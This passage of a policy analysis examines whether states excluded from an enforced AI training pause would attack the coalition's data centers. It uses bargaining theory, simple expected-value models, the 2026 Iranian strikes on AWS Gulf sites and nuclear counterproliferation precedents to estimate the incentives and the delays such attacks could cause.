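Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Let *Δ* be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and *w* the fraction of everything at stake that the war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when

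$$\Delta(1-w) > w$$

If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, *Δ* has to be more than 0.25. If it would destroy half or more, *Δ* would have to be more than 1, which is impossible, so in this model no shift in power can justify such a war. A nuclear war between the coalition and an excluded state would be that destructive, while covert sabotage would destroy very little. The model does not fit sabotage exactly, because it treats fighting as a contest for everything and sabotage would only slow the coalition down. But it suggests that the commitment problem is more likely to lead to attacks that destroy little than to open war.

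The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. When the shift is slow, the rising state can offset each small change with an immediate concession. A fast shift requires concessions that continue into the future, when the rising state will no longer have any reason to make them. A coalition whose lead grew over decades could therefore keep the peace more easily than one on the verge of an intelligence recursion.

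### What neither side could promise

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. States usually keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishment, so its earlier treaties would not restrain it. The essay estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain this advantage if it built superintelligence alone. It adds that rivals might happily accept another country's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the benefits, so they would be risking war because they lacked that guarantee.

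One possible guarantee is an AI that refuses to help its own government dominate others. In his IAPS review, Delaney discusses a version in which the rules governing US models would forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would bind itself so strictly. An excluded state would also have to confirm that the rule was really in the model, which it could hardly do from outside.

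Under a two-sided pause, the coalition would make an easier promise, not to train. If it broke that promise, other states would have at least the breakout time to respond before a new model existed. They could still impose sanctions or sabotage the training run. The commitment problem would become severe only if the coalition could restart training and become dominant before anyone responded.

The excluded state would also have trouble making promises that others believed. A coalition might offer it chips in exchange for not attacking, but chips are a source of power, and the state could use them to demand more. Fearon describes a similar problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought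 a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

Concessions of this kind need not end in war. Powell discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that affects their military strength, and they never fight as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. Bargaining can break down when a single concession changes it sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might. The number of chips needed for a frontier training run may be a similar threshold, and a coalition could hand over chips in lots well below that number. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack.

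Secrecy would make any bargain harder. According to Fearon, Japan knew before its 1904 war with Russia that its army was better than the Russians believed, but it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win. An excluded state with hidden access to the coalition's computers would face the same difficulty. If it revealed that access to make its threat believable, the coalition would shut it off. The state might have to either make a threat that nobody believed or attack, which would use up its best means of threatening the coalition.

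### What a nuclear arsenal would protect

In his September 2025 chapter for Perry World House, which does not apply the commitment problem to AI, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state would have less to fear from a rival's AGI than many strategists assume. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 percent of China's, yet its arsenal makes invading it extremely dangerous.

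Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. Even a state with AGI would struggle to avoid this contest. To disarm a nuclear power, it would have to complete thousands of uncertain steps that it could never rehearse together, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. A perfect missile defense would not be enough either, because the weaker state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

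If Fearon is right, an excluded state with a well-protected arsenal has little reason to start a war over someone else's training run. His argument has two weaknesses when applied to a pause. It is strongest on the threat of conquest, but leaders may also fear losing power in other ways, and he expects AGI to make propaganda and subversion worse. The excluded state would also have to judge whether its submarines were hidden well enough from AI tools it did not have and could not examine.

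Keeping the arsenal safe might also be expensive. Fearon accepts that a state might have to build more weapons and change how it bases them. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if it expects deterring a rival forever to cost more than trying to remove the threat. An excluded state in a one-sided pause could face such costs, since the coalition would keep finding new ways to threaten the state's arsenal throughout the pause.

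### When an attack would pay

A simple test brings these considerations together. Let *q* be the chance that the coalition reaches dominance if the excluded state leaves it alone, and *L* the excluded state's loss if that happens. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then *qL*. Suppose that an attack removes a share *d* of the chance of dominance, but brings major retaliation with probability *r*, at a cost of *C*. The expected loss after an attack is (1 − *d*)*qL* + *rC*. Attacking is better than doing nothing when

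$$d\,q\,L > r\,C$$

In an illustrative case, *L* is 100, *d* is 0.5, *r* is 0.3 and *C* is 60. If the coalition has an even chance of reaching dominance (*q* = 0.5), an attack reduces the excluded state's expected losses by 25 and adds 18, so the state is better off attacking. If the chance is only 10 percent, the attack reduces expected losses by 5 and still adds 18. The reduction and the addition are equal when *q* is 0.36.

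An attack might also end the coalition's own pause. In a two-sided pause, the coalition's leaders have stopped training for their own reasons, and an attack on their territory could discredit everyone who had argued for restraint. Let *e* be the chance that an attack makes the coalition restart, and *g* the amount that a restart adds to its chance of dominance. The test becomes

$$d\,q\,L > r\,C + e\,g\,L$$

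If *e* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.3, the extra cost is 12, and an attack is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.6. A one-sided pause gives the excluded state more reason to attack, because the extra cost is zero (the coalition is already training) and *q* will usually be higher.

The table shows how far the threshold moves with other assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | An attack pays if *q* is above |
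|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.36 |
| The attack might end the coalition's own pause | 0.60 |
| A secure nuclear arsenal cuts *L* to 40 | 0.90 |
| Data centers move underground, cutting *d* to 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Limited covert sabotage, with *d* at 0.1, *r* at 0.1 and *C* at 20 | 0.20 |

Covert sabotage becomes worthwhile at the lowest level of fear because it risks so little, even though it achieves little. As *q* rises, the larger attack in the first row becomes more attractive, and above 0.4 it is the better choice. A moderately worried government would therefore be more likely to send hackers, but it might consider the larger attack if it were very frightened.

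The underground case shows how a defensive measure can create a deadline for attacking. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the excluded state knows that the coalition will finish moving its data centers underground next year. Attacking now would leave it 7 better off, while attacking after the move would leave it 8 worse off. A state that might otherwise wait for better evidence would have to decide at once.

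The test leaves out the excluded state's alternatives to attacking, such as negotiating, stealing models or learning to make its own chips. It also treats each value as known, though all of them are in dispute. The size of *d* depends on how much delay an attack would cause, *q* depends on what the excluded state could learn about the coalition's training, and *r* and *C* depend on whether a conflict over data centers would stay limited.

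### Few data centers to lose

An excluded state would have few advanced AI projects to lose. If it damaged the coalition's data centers and the coalition retaliated in kind, the coalition would lose more. In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. He concludes that a state would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry to deter such an attack.

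The coalition could threaten power stations, ports, military bases or banks instead. These threats would be more frightening but harder to believe, because carrying them out would escalate the conflict. Suppose that between equal rivals, retaliation against data centers is 90 percent likely and would do 30 units of damage, so the attacker expects to lose 27. Against an attacker denied chips, the coalition must find other targets. Retaliation might then do 60 units of damage but be only 30 percent likely, so the attacker expects to lose 18. With *L* at 100 and *d* at 0.5, the threshold for *q* falls from 0.54 to 0.36. In this example, chip denial makes an attack more attractive even though retaliation, if it came, would do twice as much damage.

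The coalition would also have used up one of its best peaceful punishments, because it could not threaten to stop selling chips to a state it had already cut off.

Excluded states would still have something to lose. China has large data centers and makes some chips of its own, so it would have more to lose than the other likely excluded states. An excluded state might also value its chips more because it could not import replacements. If it used them for air defense or intelligence, losing even a small data center would hurt it.

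A coalition could restore some mutual vulnerability by giving the excluded state a supply of chips that the coalition could cut off again. Mueller argues that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. A steady supply of chips for running existing models would meet both conditions, because the excluded state would lose it by attacking. A single large delivery would not, because the state would already have the chips when it decided whether to attack.

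### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The four states that a coalition would most likely exclude have different reasons to attack and different things to lose.

| State | Main reason to attack | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| China | Chip denial would cost it a real chance of matching the coalition | It has the most trade and AI industry to lose |
| Russia | It has little hope of competing in AI by other means | Its nuclear arsenal makes it hard to dominate |
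| Iran | It has no known nuclear weapons to protect it from a dominant coalition | It has no nuclear weapons to deter retaliation either |
| North Korea | It has very little AI or trade to lose | Its arsenal already protects its rulers from invasion |

China would lose the most from an enforced pause because it is the only one of the four close to the frontier, but it would not necessarily attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and focus on spying in the meantime, expecting to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage research that China hoped to copy. Chip denial makes this plan less attractive, since a state needs chips to run a stolen model as well as to train its own. Delaney notes that China might have too little computing power to compete even with the same models. A stricter coalition could therefore remove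 China's best reason not to sabotage American AI.

Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja also name Russia as a possible attacker. By Fearon's argument, Russia has less reason to attack, since it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and has worked hard to keep it effective. Its Poseidon torpedo, for example, is nuclear-powered and can approach a coast underwater, where missile defenses cannot stop it. A Russian government that trusted its arsenal might see no need to attack. If it attacked anyway, it could expect the arsenal to give it some protection from retaliation, because few governments would want to escalate against it.

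An enforced pause would change less for Russia, Iran and North Korea than for China. None of the three was likely to train a frontier model, and Western governments have restricted their access to advanced technology for years. If being far behind were enough to make a state attack data centers, they would already have a reason. The pause might still alarm them if they had been counting on Chinese models to keep up.

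Iran is the least protected of the four. Fearon's argument for calm applies to states with nuclear weapons, and he expects AGI to make conventional forces more effective against states without them. Iran has already targeted data centers in the Gulf, but it would find it much harder to reach a training site in the United States, and the coalition could strike back without fear of a nuclear response.

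North Korea is the hardest of these states to punish. Its economy is tiny, and decades of sanctions have left other governments with little more to withhold. It also has experienced hackers, who have stolen large sums from foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms. But its rulers would gain little from wrecking an American training run unless they believed that AI could help the United States find and destroy their weapons. They might see more profit in threatening sabotage and demanding payment not to carry it out.

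In any of these countries, the leaders' interests may differ from the country's. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects its domestic rivals to share in the gains from a peaceful settlement. If fighting and winning would improve the faction's chances of staying in power, it may choose a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off. A government that had called chip denial a national humiliation might also find it hard to settle for a few shipments of older chips.

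### How likely an attack would be

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing American AI (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) includes a judgment about whether the United States would back down. Without that judgment, the chance that China both expects disempowerment and attacks effectively is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The chance that China attempts an attack would be higher, because Delaney counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He also treats the three judgments as largely independent, though he admits that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

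An enforced pause would change each judgment. Delaney's main doubt about the first is that disempowerment may seem too speculative to Chinese officials, many of whom are less convinced than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. One reader of the IAPS review thought even 70 percent was too high. The reader expected Chinese technology companies to keep assuring the leadership that they were only slightly behind, which would make disempowerment hard to imagine. They could not keep saying this for long if a coalition had cut off their chips while continuing its own training. The 70 percent estimate may therefore be too low for a one-sided pause.

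In the same pause, China would be more likely to turn to sabotage, because it could no longer expect to follow close behind the United States. It would still have strong reasons to avoid missiles. Delaney points out that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, so an attack on a data center in Texas might look like the start of a nuclear war. Another reader put the chance of cyberattacks and other limited sabotage at about 95 percent, but of direct strikes at only 20 percent.

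The United States would be less likely to back down in a one-sided pause. Delaney expects Washington to accept a slowdown more readily if China slows its own AI work in return, but a state that the coalition has already stopped by force has nothing comparable to offer. Suppose, for illustration, that chip denial raises his first two figures to 85 and 70 percent and cuts the third to 40 percent. The chance of an effective attack would rise from 42 to about 60 percent, but the chance that MAIM slows American AI would stay almost the same, at about 24 percent.

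Under a two-sided pause, China might still expect to be disempowered if the coalition built superintelligence, but it would have no reason to attack while it believed that nobody was building it. If the coalition considered restarting, it could back down by staying paused. Delaney notes that American leaders might not have to admit to giving in, because they could cite their own safety concerns. In a two-sided pause this explanation would be easy to believe, because the coalition would have given the same reason when it stopped.

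Burdette and Demelash of RAND see less danger of war. Their 2025 paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the variables that push states toward preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A version of the study titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

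That comparison suggests that the coalition might be the more likely attacker in a one-sided pause. Once only the coalition had AGI, an excluded state that learned to make advanced chips would threaten the coalition's monopoly. The coalition might then bomb the new factories, much as Abecassis's early red line would allow. The excluded state would have to consider this before spending years building its own chip industry, and it might prepare an attack on the coalition's data centers as a deterrent.

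### Japan in 1941 and embargoes that ended peacefully

The best-known case of an embargo followed by an attack is Japan's. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon cut off its oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies joined the embargo. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last perhaps two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its advance toward the oil fields of Southeast Asia. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state driven by strategic desperation into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate.

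The case also fits the commitment problem. The United States had begun building a far larger navy in 1940, so Japan's chances in a war would get worse every year. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that if they gave way, they would remain dependent on American oil and have no defense against the next demand.

Most embargoes have not led the target to attack. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union responded by spying, smuggling and copying Western designs. When Arab oil producers cut off the United States in October 1973, American officials discussed seizing oil fields but did not do so, and most of the producers lifted the embargo the following March. China has faced American chip controls since 2022 and has responded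 with its own export restrictions and heavy investment in domestic chips.

CoCom is the closest precedent for chip denial, since it kept computing technology from a nuclear-armed superpower for 45 years. But it did not threaten to leave the Soviet Union defenseless, because the Soviet government could fall behind in computers and still destroy the United States, and both governments knew this. An enforced pause would resemble CoCom if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but it would be more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to believe he was wrong.

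These peaceful cases may also make embargoes look safer than they are, because governments tend to avoid embargoes that they expect to start a war. Histories of preventive war can instead overstate the danger of shifts in power, because they leave out the shifts that passed without a war. This applies to A. J. P. Taylor's claim, quoted by Fearon, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon also cites, argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon reads 1914 in this way, arguing that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but that at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped Russia would back down.

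Japan had reasons to fight in 1941 besides the embargo. It was four years into a war with China and was burning oil it could not replace, which gave its leaders a deadline. Chips wear out and become obsolete, but they are not consumed like oil, so the excluded state's existing computers would keep working for years after the last shipment. Its deadline would come from the coalition's progress. In a one-sided pause, that deadline could be as pressing as Japan's oil shortage. In a two-sided pause, the excluded state would have no deadline unless it suspected a restart.

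Japan could also hope to capture the oil it needed, whereas an excluded state would not get any chips by destroying an American data center. If its leaders reasoned as Japan's did, their first target would more likely be the chip factories in Taiwan, although these might be useless after an invasion because they depend on foreign equipment and expertise. Data centers could still come under attack later. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, and Delaney thinks that once such a war began, attacks on American soil would seem much less outlandish.

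## How much delay would an attack buy?

An excluded state that attacked a data center would mostly just delay its rival, so the attack would be worth the risks only if the damage lasted. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are one real case of such damage, and decades of attacks on nuclear programs provide several looser comparisons.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

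The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. On March 1 Iran retaliated, and some of its drones damaged data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Fortune (2026) reported that week that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that the water used on the fires did further harm. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, described this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

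AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of data centers meant to keep working when another cluster fails. The UAE region had three. AWS (2026) reported in customer notices that most services shifted to the other two zones after the first failed. A second zone failed within a day. Storage and databases then returned errors across the region, and customers could no longer start new machines. Banking apps, payment platforms and corporate services in the Gulf went down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

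Amazon's forecasts of the repair time grew steadily longer:

| Date of notice | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery in the UAE was several hours away |
| March 2 | Recovery would take at least a day |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations in the UAE and Bahrain would take several months |
| September 15 | AWS could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, or only in Bahrain |

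In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted, more than eight months after the first strikes. It has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Customers recovered much faster than the buildings. After the first zone in Bahrain failed in March, AWS urged customers to move their work elsewhere, and most had done so before a second zone failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Others restored their systems from backups. The physical damage has lasted most of a year, but most customers seem to have lost service for weeks at most. An attacker who wanted to stop a particular piece of work would care about how long service was lost.

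The case is an imperfect guide to an attack on frontier training, because these were cloud sites and nobody has identified them as places where developers trained frontier models. Cloud customers run thousands of separate jobs, which can move to Europe or Asia one at a time. A frontier training run is a single enormous job that could move only to another site with enough chips. The Wall Street Journal also reports that AI data centers tend to be far larger and costlier than the buildings Iran hit. Both differences suggest that a similar strike on a training site would cause a longer delay.

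The war probably slowed the repairs. AWS had to work with local authorities, protect its staff and plan for further attacks. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Engineers repairing a site in Indiana after a single attack would have an easier time. Amazon's notices describe lost services rather than destroyed machines, so we can't use them to separate the time needed to replace chips from the time needed to make a building safe.

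### The threat to Stargate UAE

In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 18 companies they might target, including American technology giants and G42, the Emirati company leading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran then threatened the campus's first large project, a $30 billion Stargate data center planned with OpenAI, but did not strike it.

The threats continued in October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that help AI companies Iran considers complicit in attacks on it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). He told them not to give those companies money, land or energy.

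Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects across the Gulf, though insurance costs have risen sharply. But in September OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The Wall Street Journal reports that the deal appears to have stalled. Emirati officials have considered underground buildings and drone defenses, and may spread the campus across the country.

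A threat can therefore cause some delay without an attack, if tenants wait and governments redesign their plans. It is unclear how much of the Gulf's delay comes from Iran's threats, because EnterpriseAM also mentions shortages caused by data center construction worldwide and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Tenants can also rent outside the Gulf, so they lose little by waiting. A coalition deciding whether to restart training at home would have less reason to wait.

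### How concentrated frontier computing is

Help Net Security describes a model of AI as an instrument of national power, built by the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. The model includes estimates for eleven frontier AI data centers in the United States and China. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. So even among the few frontier sites, one can draw two and a half times as much power as another.

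The model cannot show how much delay an attack would cause. It maps how a country's computing, electricity, data and workforce affect one another but does not simulate them numerically, and the researchers call their forecasts notional. It also treats two competing nations symmetrically: each can build up its own resources and degrade the other's. An enforced pause would remove that symmetry, since only the coalition could replace its losses with new advanced chips.

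An attack could remove more of a coalition's computing capacity if that capacity were concentrated in a few large sites. Suppose a coalition has three sites about the size of Project Rainier, at 750 megawatts each, and seven about the size of Abilene, at 300. An attack that stopped the three largest would remove 2,250 of the coalition's 4,350 megawatts, or 52 percent. If the same capacity were spread evenly over 29 sites of 150 megawatts, losing any three would remove about 10 percent. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so replacing the three largest sites would cost at least $112 billion.

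The delay to a training run could be longer or shorter than these percentages suggest. If a run has to stay on one site, one planned for four months at a 750-megawatt site would take ten months at the largest surviving site. If developers can link distant sites efficiently, the run might finish on time, because the seven surviving sites would together have almost three times the capacity of the lost one. Better methods for training across distant sites would therefore make each attack less useful, even if the coalition moved no chips.

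A coalition that had lost its main training sites could also divert chips from commercial services to training, if those chips were suitable and well enough connected. That would anger paying customers and the companies that depend on them. A government might accept this if it believed a frontier model was vital to its security, but probably not if it wanted the model mainly for economic growth.

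Losing grid power would not necessarily stop a site either. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost grid power in two recent events. The paper is about whether American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, but backup power would also make it harder for an attacker to shut down a site.

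On July 22, 2026, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. A brief blackout might therefore delay a training run little or not at all. The event does not prove that a frontier site could train for months without the grid, because operators use backup power to get through interruptions.

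Colgan and colleagues also point out that the sites able to run a finished model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to train one. An attack on the coalition's largest data centers could stop it from training a new model but leave it with full use of the models it already had. An excluded state that feared the existing models, because they were good at hacking or weapons research, would gain much less from an attack than one that feared only the next generation.

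### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

The nuclear record is longer but more disputed. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt it and never produced plutonium for a bomb there. Those who consider the raid a success add that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, when its defeat in the Gulf War let inspectors search the country.

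Critics reply that the raid made Iraq try harder. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and international inspectors and French technicians would have monitored it. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq's weapons effort lacked direction before 1981 and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret program based on enriched uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the program's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of what Hamza said, but the inspectors who arrived in 1991 found an enrichment program far larger than foreign governments had suspected.

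Both accounts could be right, since the raid closed one route to a bomb and may have sped up Iraq's progress on another. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact, so there is no agreement on how long the delay was, or even whether there was one.

Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and its effect is better documented. According to MIRI, it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Obama administration officials reportedly believed it set Iran back 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted this, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The two sides disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about how quickly Iran would have expanded without the attack.

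A similar loss would delay a training run only slightly. If a coalition lost 11 percent of its chips and carried on with the rest, a run planned for four months would take about two weeks longer. Covert sabotage might do more harm by making engineers distrust their equipment, since they might stop a run for weeks to look for the source of the problem.

The attacks on Iran since June 2025 used far more force, and officials still disagreed about how long they would delay its nuclear program. Israel struck first, and the United States bombed three major nuclear sites on June 22. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later publicly estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate,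 thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

Inspectors have not been able to resolve the disagreement. Before the strikes, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched the material further, and the IAEA lost track of where it was. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, which nobody had inspected since the June 2025 strikes, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. The bombing almost certainly delayed Iran's nuclear program, but it also left other governments knowing much less about what Iran was doing.

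The same could happen in a pause. If the coalition had been letting the excluded state's inspectors into its data centers, it would probably expel them after an attack. The excluded state would then have gained some months of delay but would find it harder to tell when the delay had ended.

American officials considered the limits of delay before deciding not to attack China's nuclear program. In 1963 President Kennedy was alarmed at the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and his envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year argued against a strike. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, that the United States might not know where all the important sites were, and that China could rebuild.

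In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They added that if war with China broke out for other reasons, they would look closely at striking its nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which they had not thought it could yet produce in sufficient quantity. A strike based on their estimates might have missed the most advanced part of the program.

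That mistake would be harder to make with frontier training, which needs enormous buildings full of chips. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of material, and Iraq and Iran could continue some of their work at sites unknown to outsiders. A coalition could not hide an equal replacement for Project Rainier so easily. In this respect, an attack on data centers could probably achieve more than attacks did in the nuclear cases.

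In another respect, nuclear precedents overstate the delay. Much of a nuclear program's progress is stored in material that took years to produce, and a bomb can bury or scatter that material. AI developers' progress is stored in model weights, training data and the knowledge of their staff, and they can keep copies of the weights and data in several places at almost no cost compared with training. Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, but few developers would keep the only copy of a model worth billions of dollars in the building where they trained it.

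### A rough estimate for a site that is training

These cases support a rough estimate. Covert sabotage of a training run in progress would probably delay the coalition by a few days to three months, because its engineers could return to a saved copy of the model once they had found the fault. A physical attack that stopped the largest few sites might delay it by three months to a year. That delay would be closer to three months if the coalition could link its remaining sites or divert chips from customers, and closer to a year if it had to rebuild a site before it could train at all.

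A delay of much more than a year would probably require repeated attacks, or damage to the chip factories as well as the data centers. Amazon's experience in Bahrain fits this. The first strike disabled part of its cloud region there, and the region became unavailable only after more damage in April.

Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. That looks high if China used only covert methods, but reasonable if it was also willing to use missiles against a coalition that had concentrated its chips. A coalition that had already spread its training over many sites would probably lose less time in either case.

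The value of the time gained also depends on who can use it. In an open race, a delay of six months to a year could erase the entire American lead over China, as Amodei estimates it, because Chinese companies would keep training while American ones rebuilt. A state denied chips under an enforced pause would have too few to catch up this way. It could use the time to negotiate, better protect its nuclear arsenal, or continue building its own chip industry. Negotiation can move quickly, but a country without advanced chip factories needs many years to build them, and one attack would provide only a small part of that time. The same delay is therefore worth less to a state without chips, unless it attacks to prevent something it expects to happen soon.

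In a one-sided pause, a state denied chips might expect an attack to gain it useful time. If the rival coalition was months from an intelligence recursion, even a short delay could give the coalition's leaders or public time to reconsider. Whether they did would depend largely on whether the attack made them more cautious or more determined.

### When the target is idle

In a two-sided pause, the data centers still serve customers, but no frontier training runs are in progress for an attacker to destroy. An attack would remove part of the coalition's ability to restart training, and the coalition could begin repairs at once.

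The delay would then depend on when the coalition meant to restart. Let *t* be the time from the attack to the planned restart, and *R* the time needed to replace what the attack destroyed. Let *s* be the share of capacity lost, and *T* the length of the planned run with every site working. If the coalition can pool its surviving sites and *R* is greater than *t*, the attack delays the end of the run by

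$$s \times \min\left(R - t,\ \frac{T}{1-s}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets applies when the run starts slowly and speeds up after repairs are finished. The second applies when the surviving sites finish the whole run before repairs are finished. If the coalition finishes repairs before it wants to restart, the delay is zero.

Suppose that repairs take 12 months and the planned run takes four. Using the invented sites from earlier, the delays in months are:

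| Time of attack | Three smaller sites stop (10% of capacity) | Three largest sites stop (52%) | All sites stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the restart | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 6 months before | 0.5 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 9 months before | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 12 months before or earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the complete destruction of the coalition's sites would cause no delay if the coalition did not plan to resume training for another year. The excluded state would have risked war to destroy equipment that its rival was not yet using for the training the state feared. To cause a delay, an attack would have to come shortly before or after training resumed, when the excluded state would be least able to wait for better evidence.

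The formula leaves out several factors that would shorten the delay further. A coalition that lost five-year-old chips would replace them with newer, better ones and might then train faster than before. Its researchers would also keep their knowledge. If they could work on theory or small experiments during rebuilding, they might find ways to train with less computing. A one-third cut in computing would shorten a four-month run by about six weeks.

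Other effects could lengthen the delay. The coalition might decide to rebuild underground, which would take far longer than ordinary construction. Insurers and local governments might resist rebuilding in the same place. If an attack hit many sites at once, the coalition's members might compete for the first replacement chips. A war would make each of these problems worse, as it has in the Gulf.

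An excluded state could try to make the delay permanent by attacking again whenever the coalition had nearly finished its repairs. But covert access that worked once might not work again, and each missile strike would give the coalition another reason to retaliate. The United States and Israel were willing to attack Iran again within nine months of the June 2025 strikes, but Iran could do much less to punish them than a US-led coalition could do to most excluded states.

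An attack on an idle site might also bring frontier training closer. Suppose that the coalition would otherwise have stayed paused for another five years, and that an attack causes damage that takes a year to repair. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that the attack turns the coalition against the pause, and that it then restarts as soon as the repairs are complete, four years early. Otherwise, the repairs finish long before the planned restart, and the attack causes no delay. On average, the attack brings the restart forward by a year. Critics of the Osirak raid describe a similar result, although Iraq, unlike the coalition, had been about to start its reactor.

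## Could an excluded state tell whether the coalition had stopped training?

An excluded state that planned to strike when the coalition resumed training would first have to notice the restart. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued that MAIM depends on rivals tracking each other's progress and that, for four reasons, they will often fail to do so.

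Governments can count chips and data centers, but they may miss progress that comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many American developers.

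Advances may also come too suddenly for a government to notice a breakthrough, confirm it and respond. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some at several sites, and a foreign intelligence service would have to follow them all.

Spying can make a rivalry worse. An agent who reports on a lab's progress can also steal its research, and the lab's government cannot tell which the agent came to do. Each side therefore has reason to hide its work, and perhaps to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

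### False alarms and missed warnings

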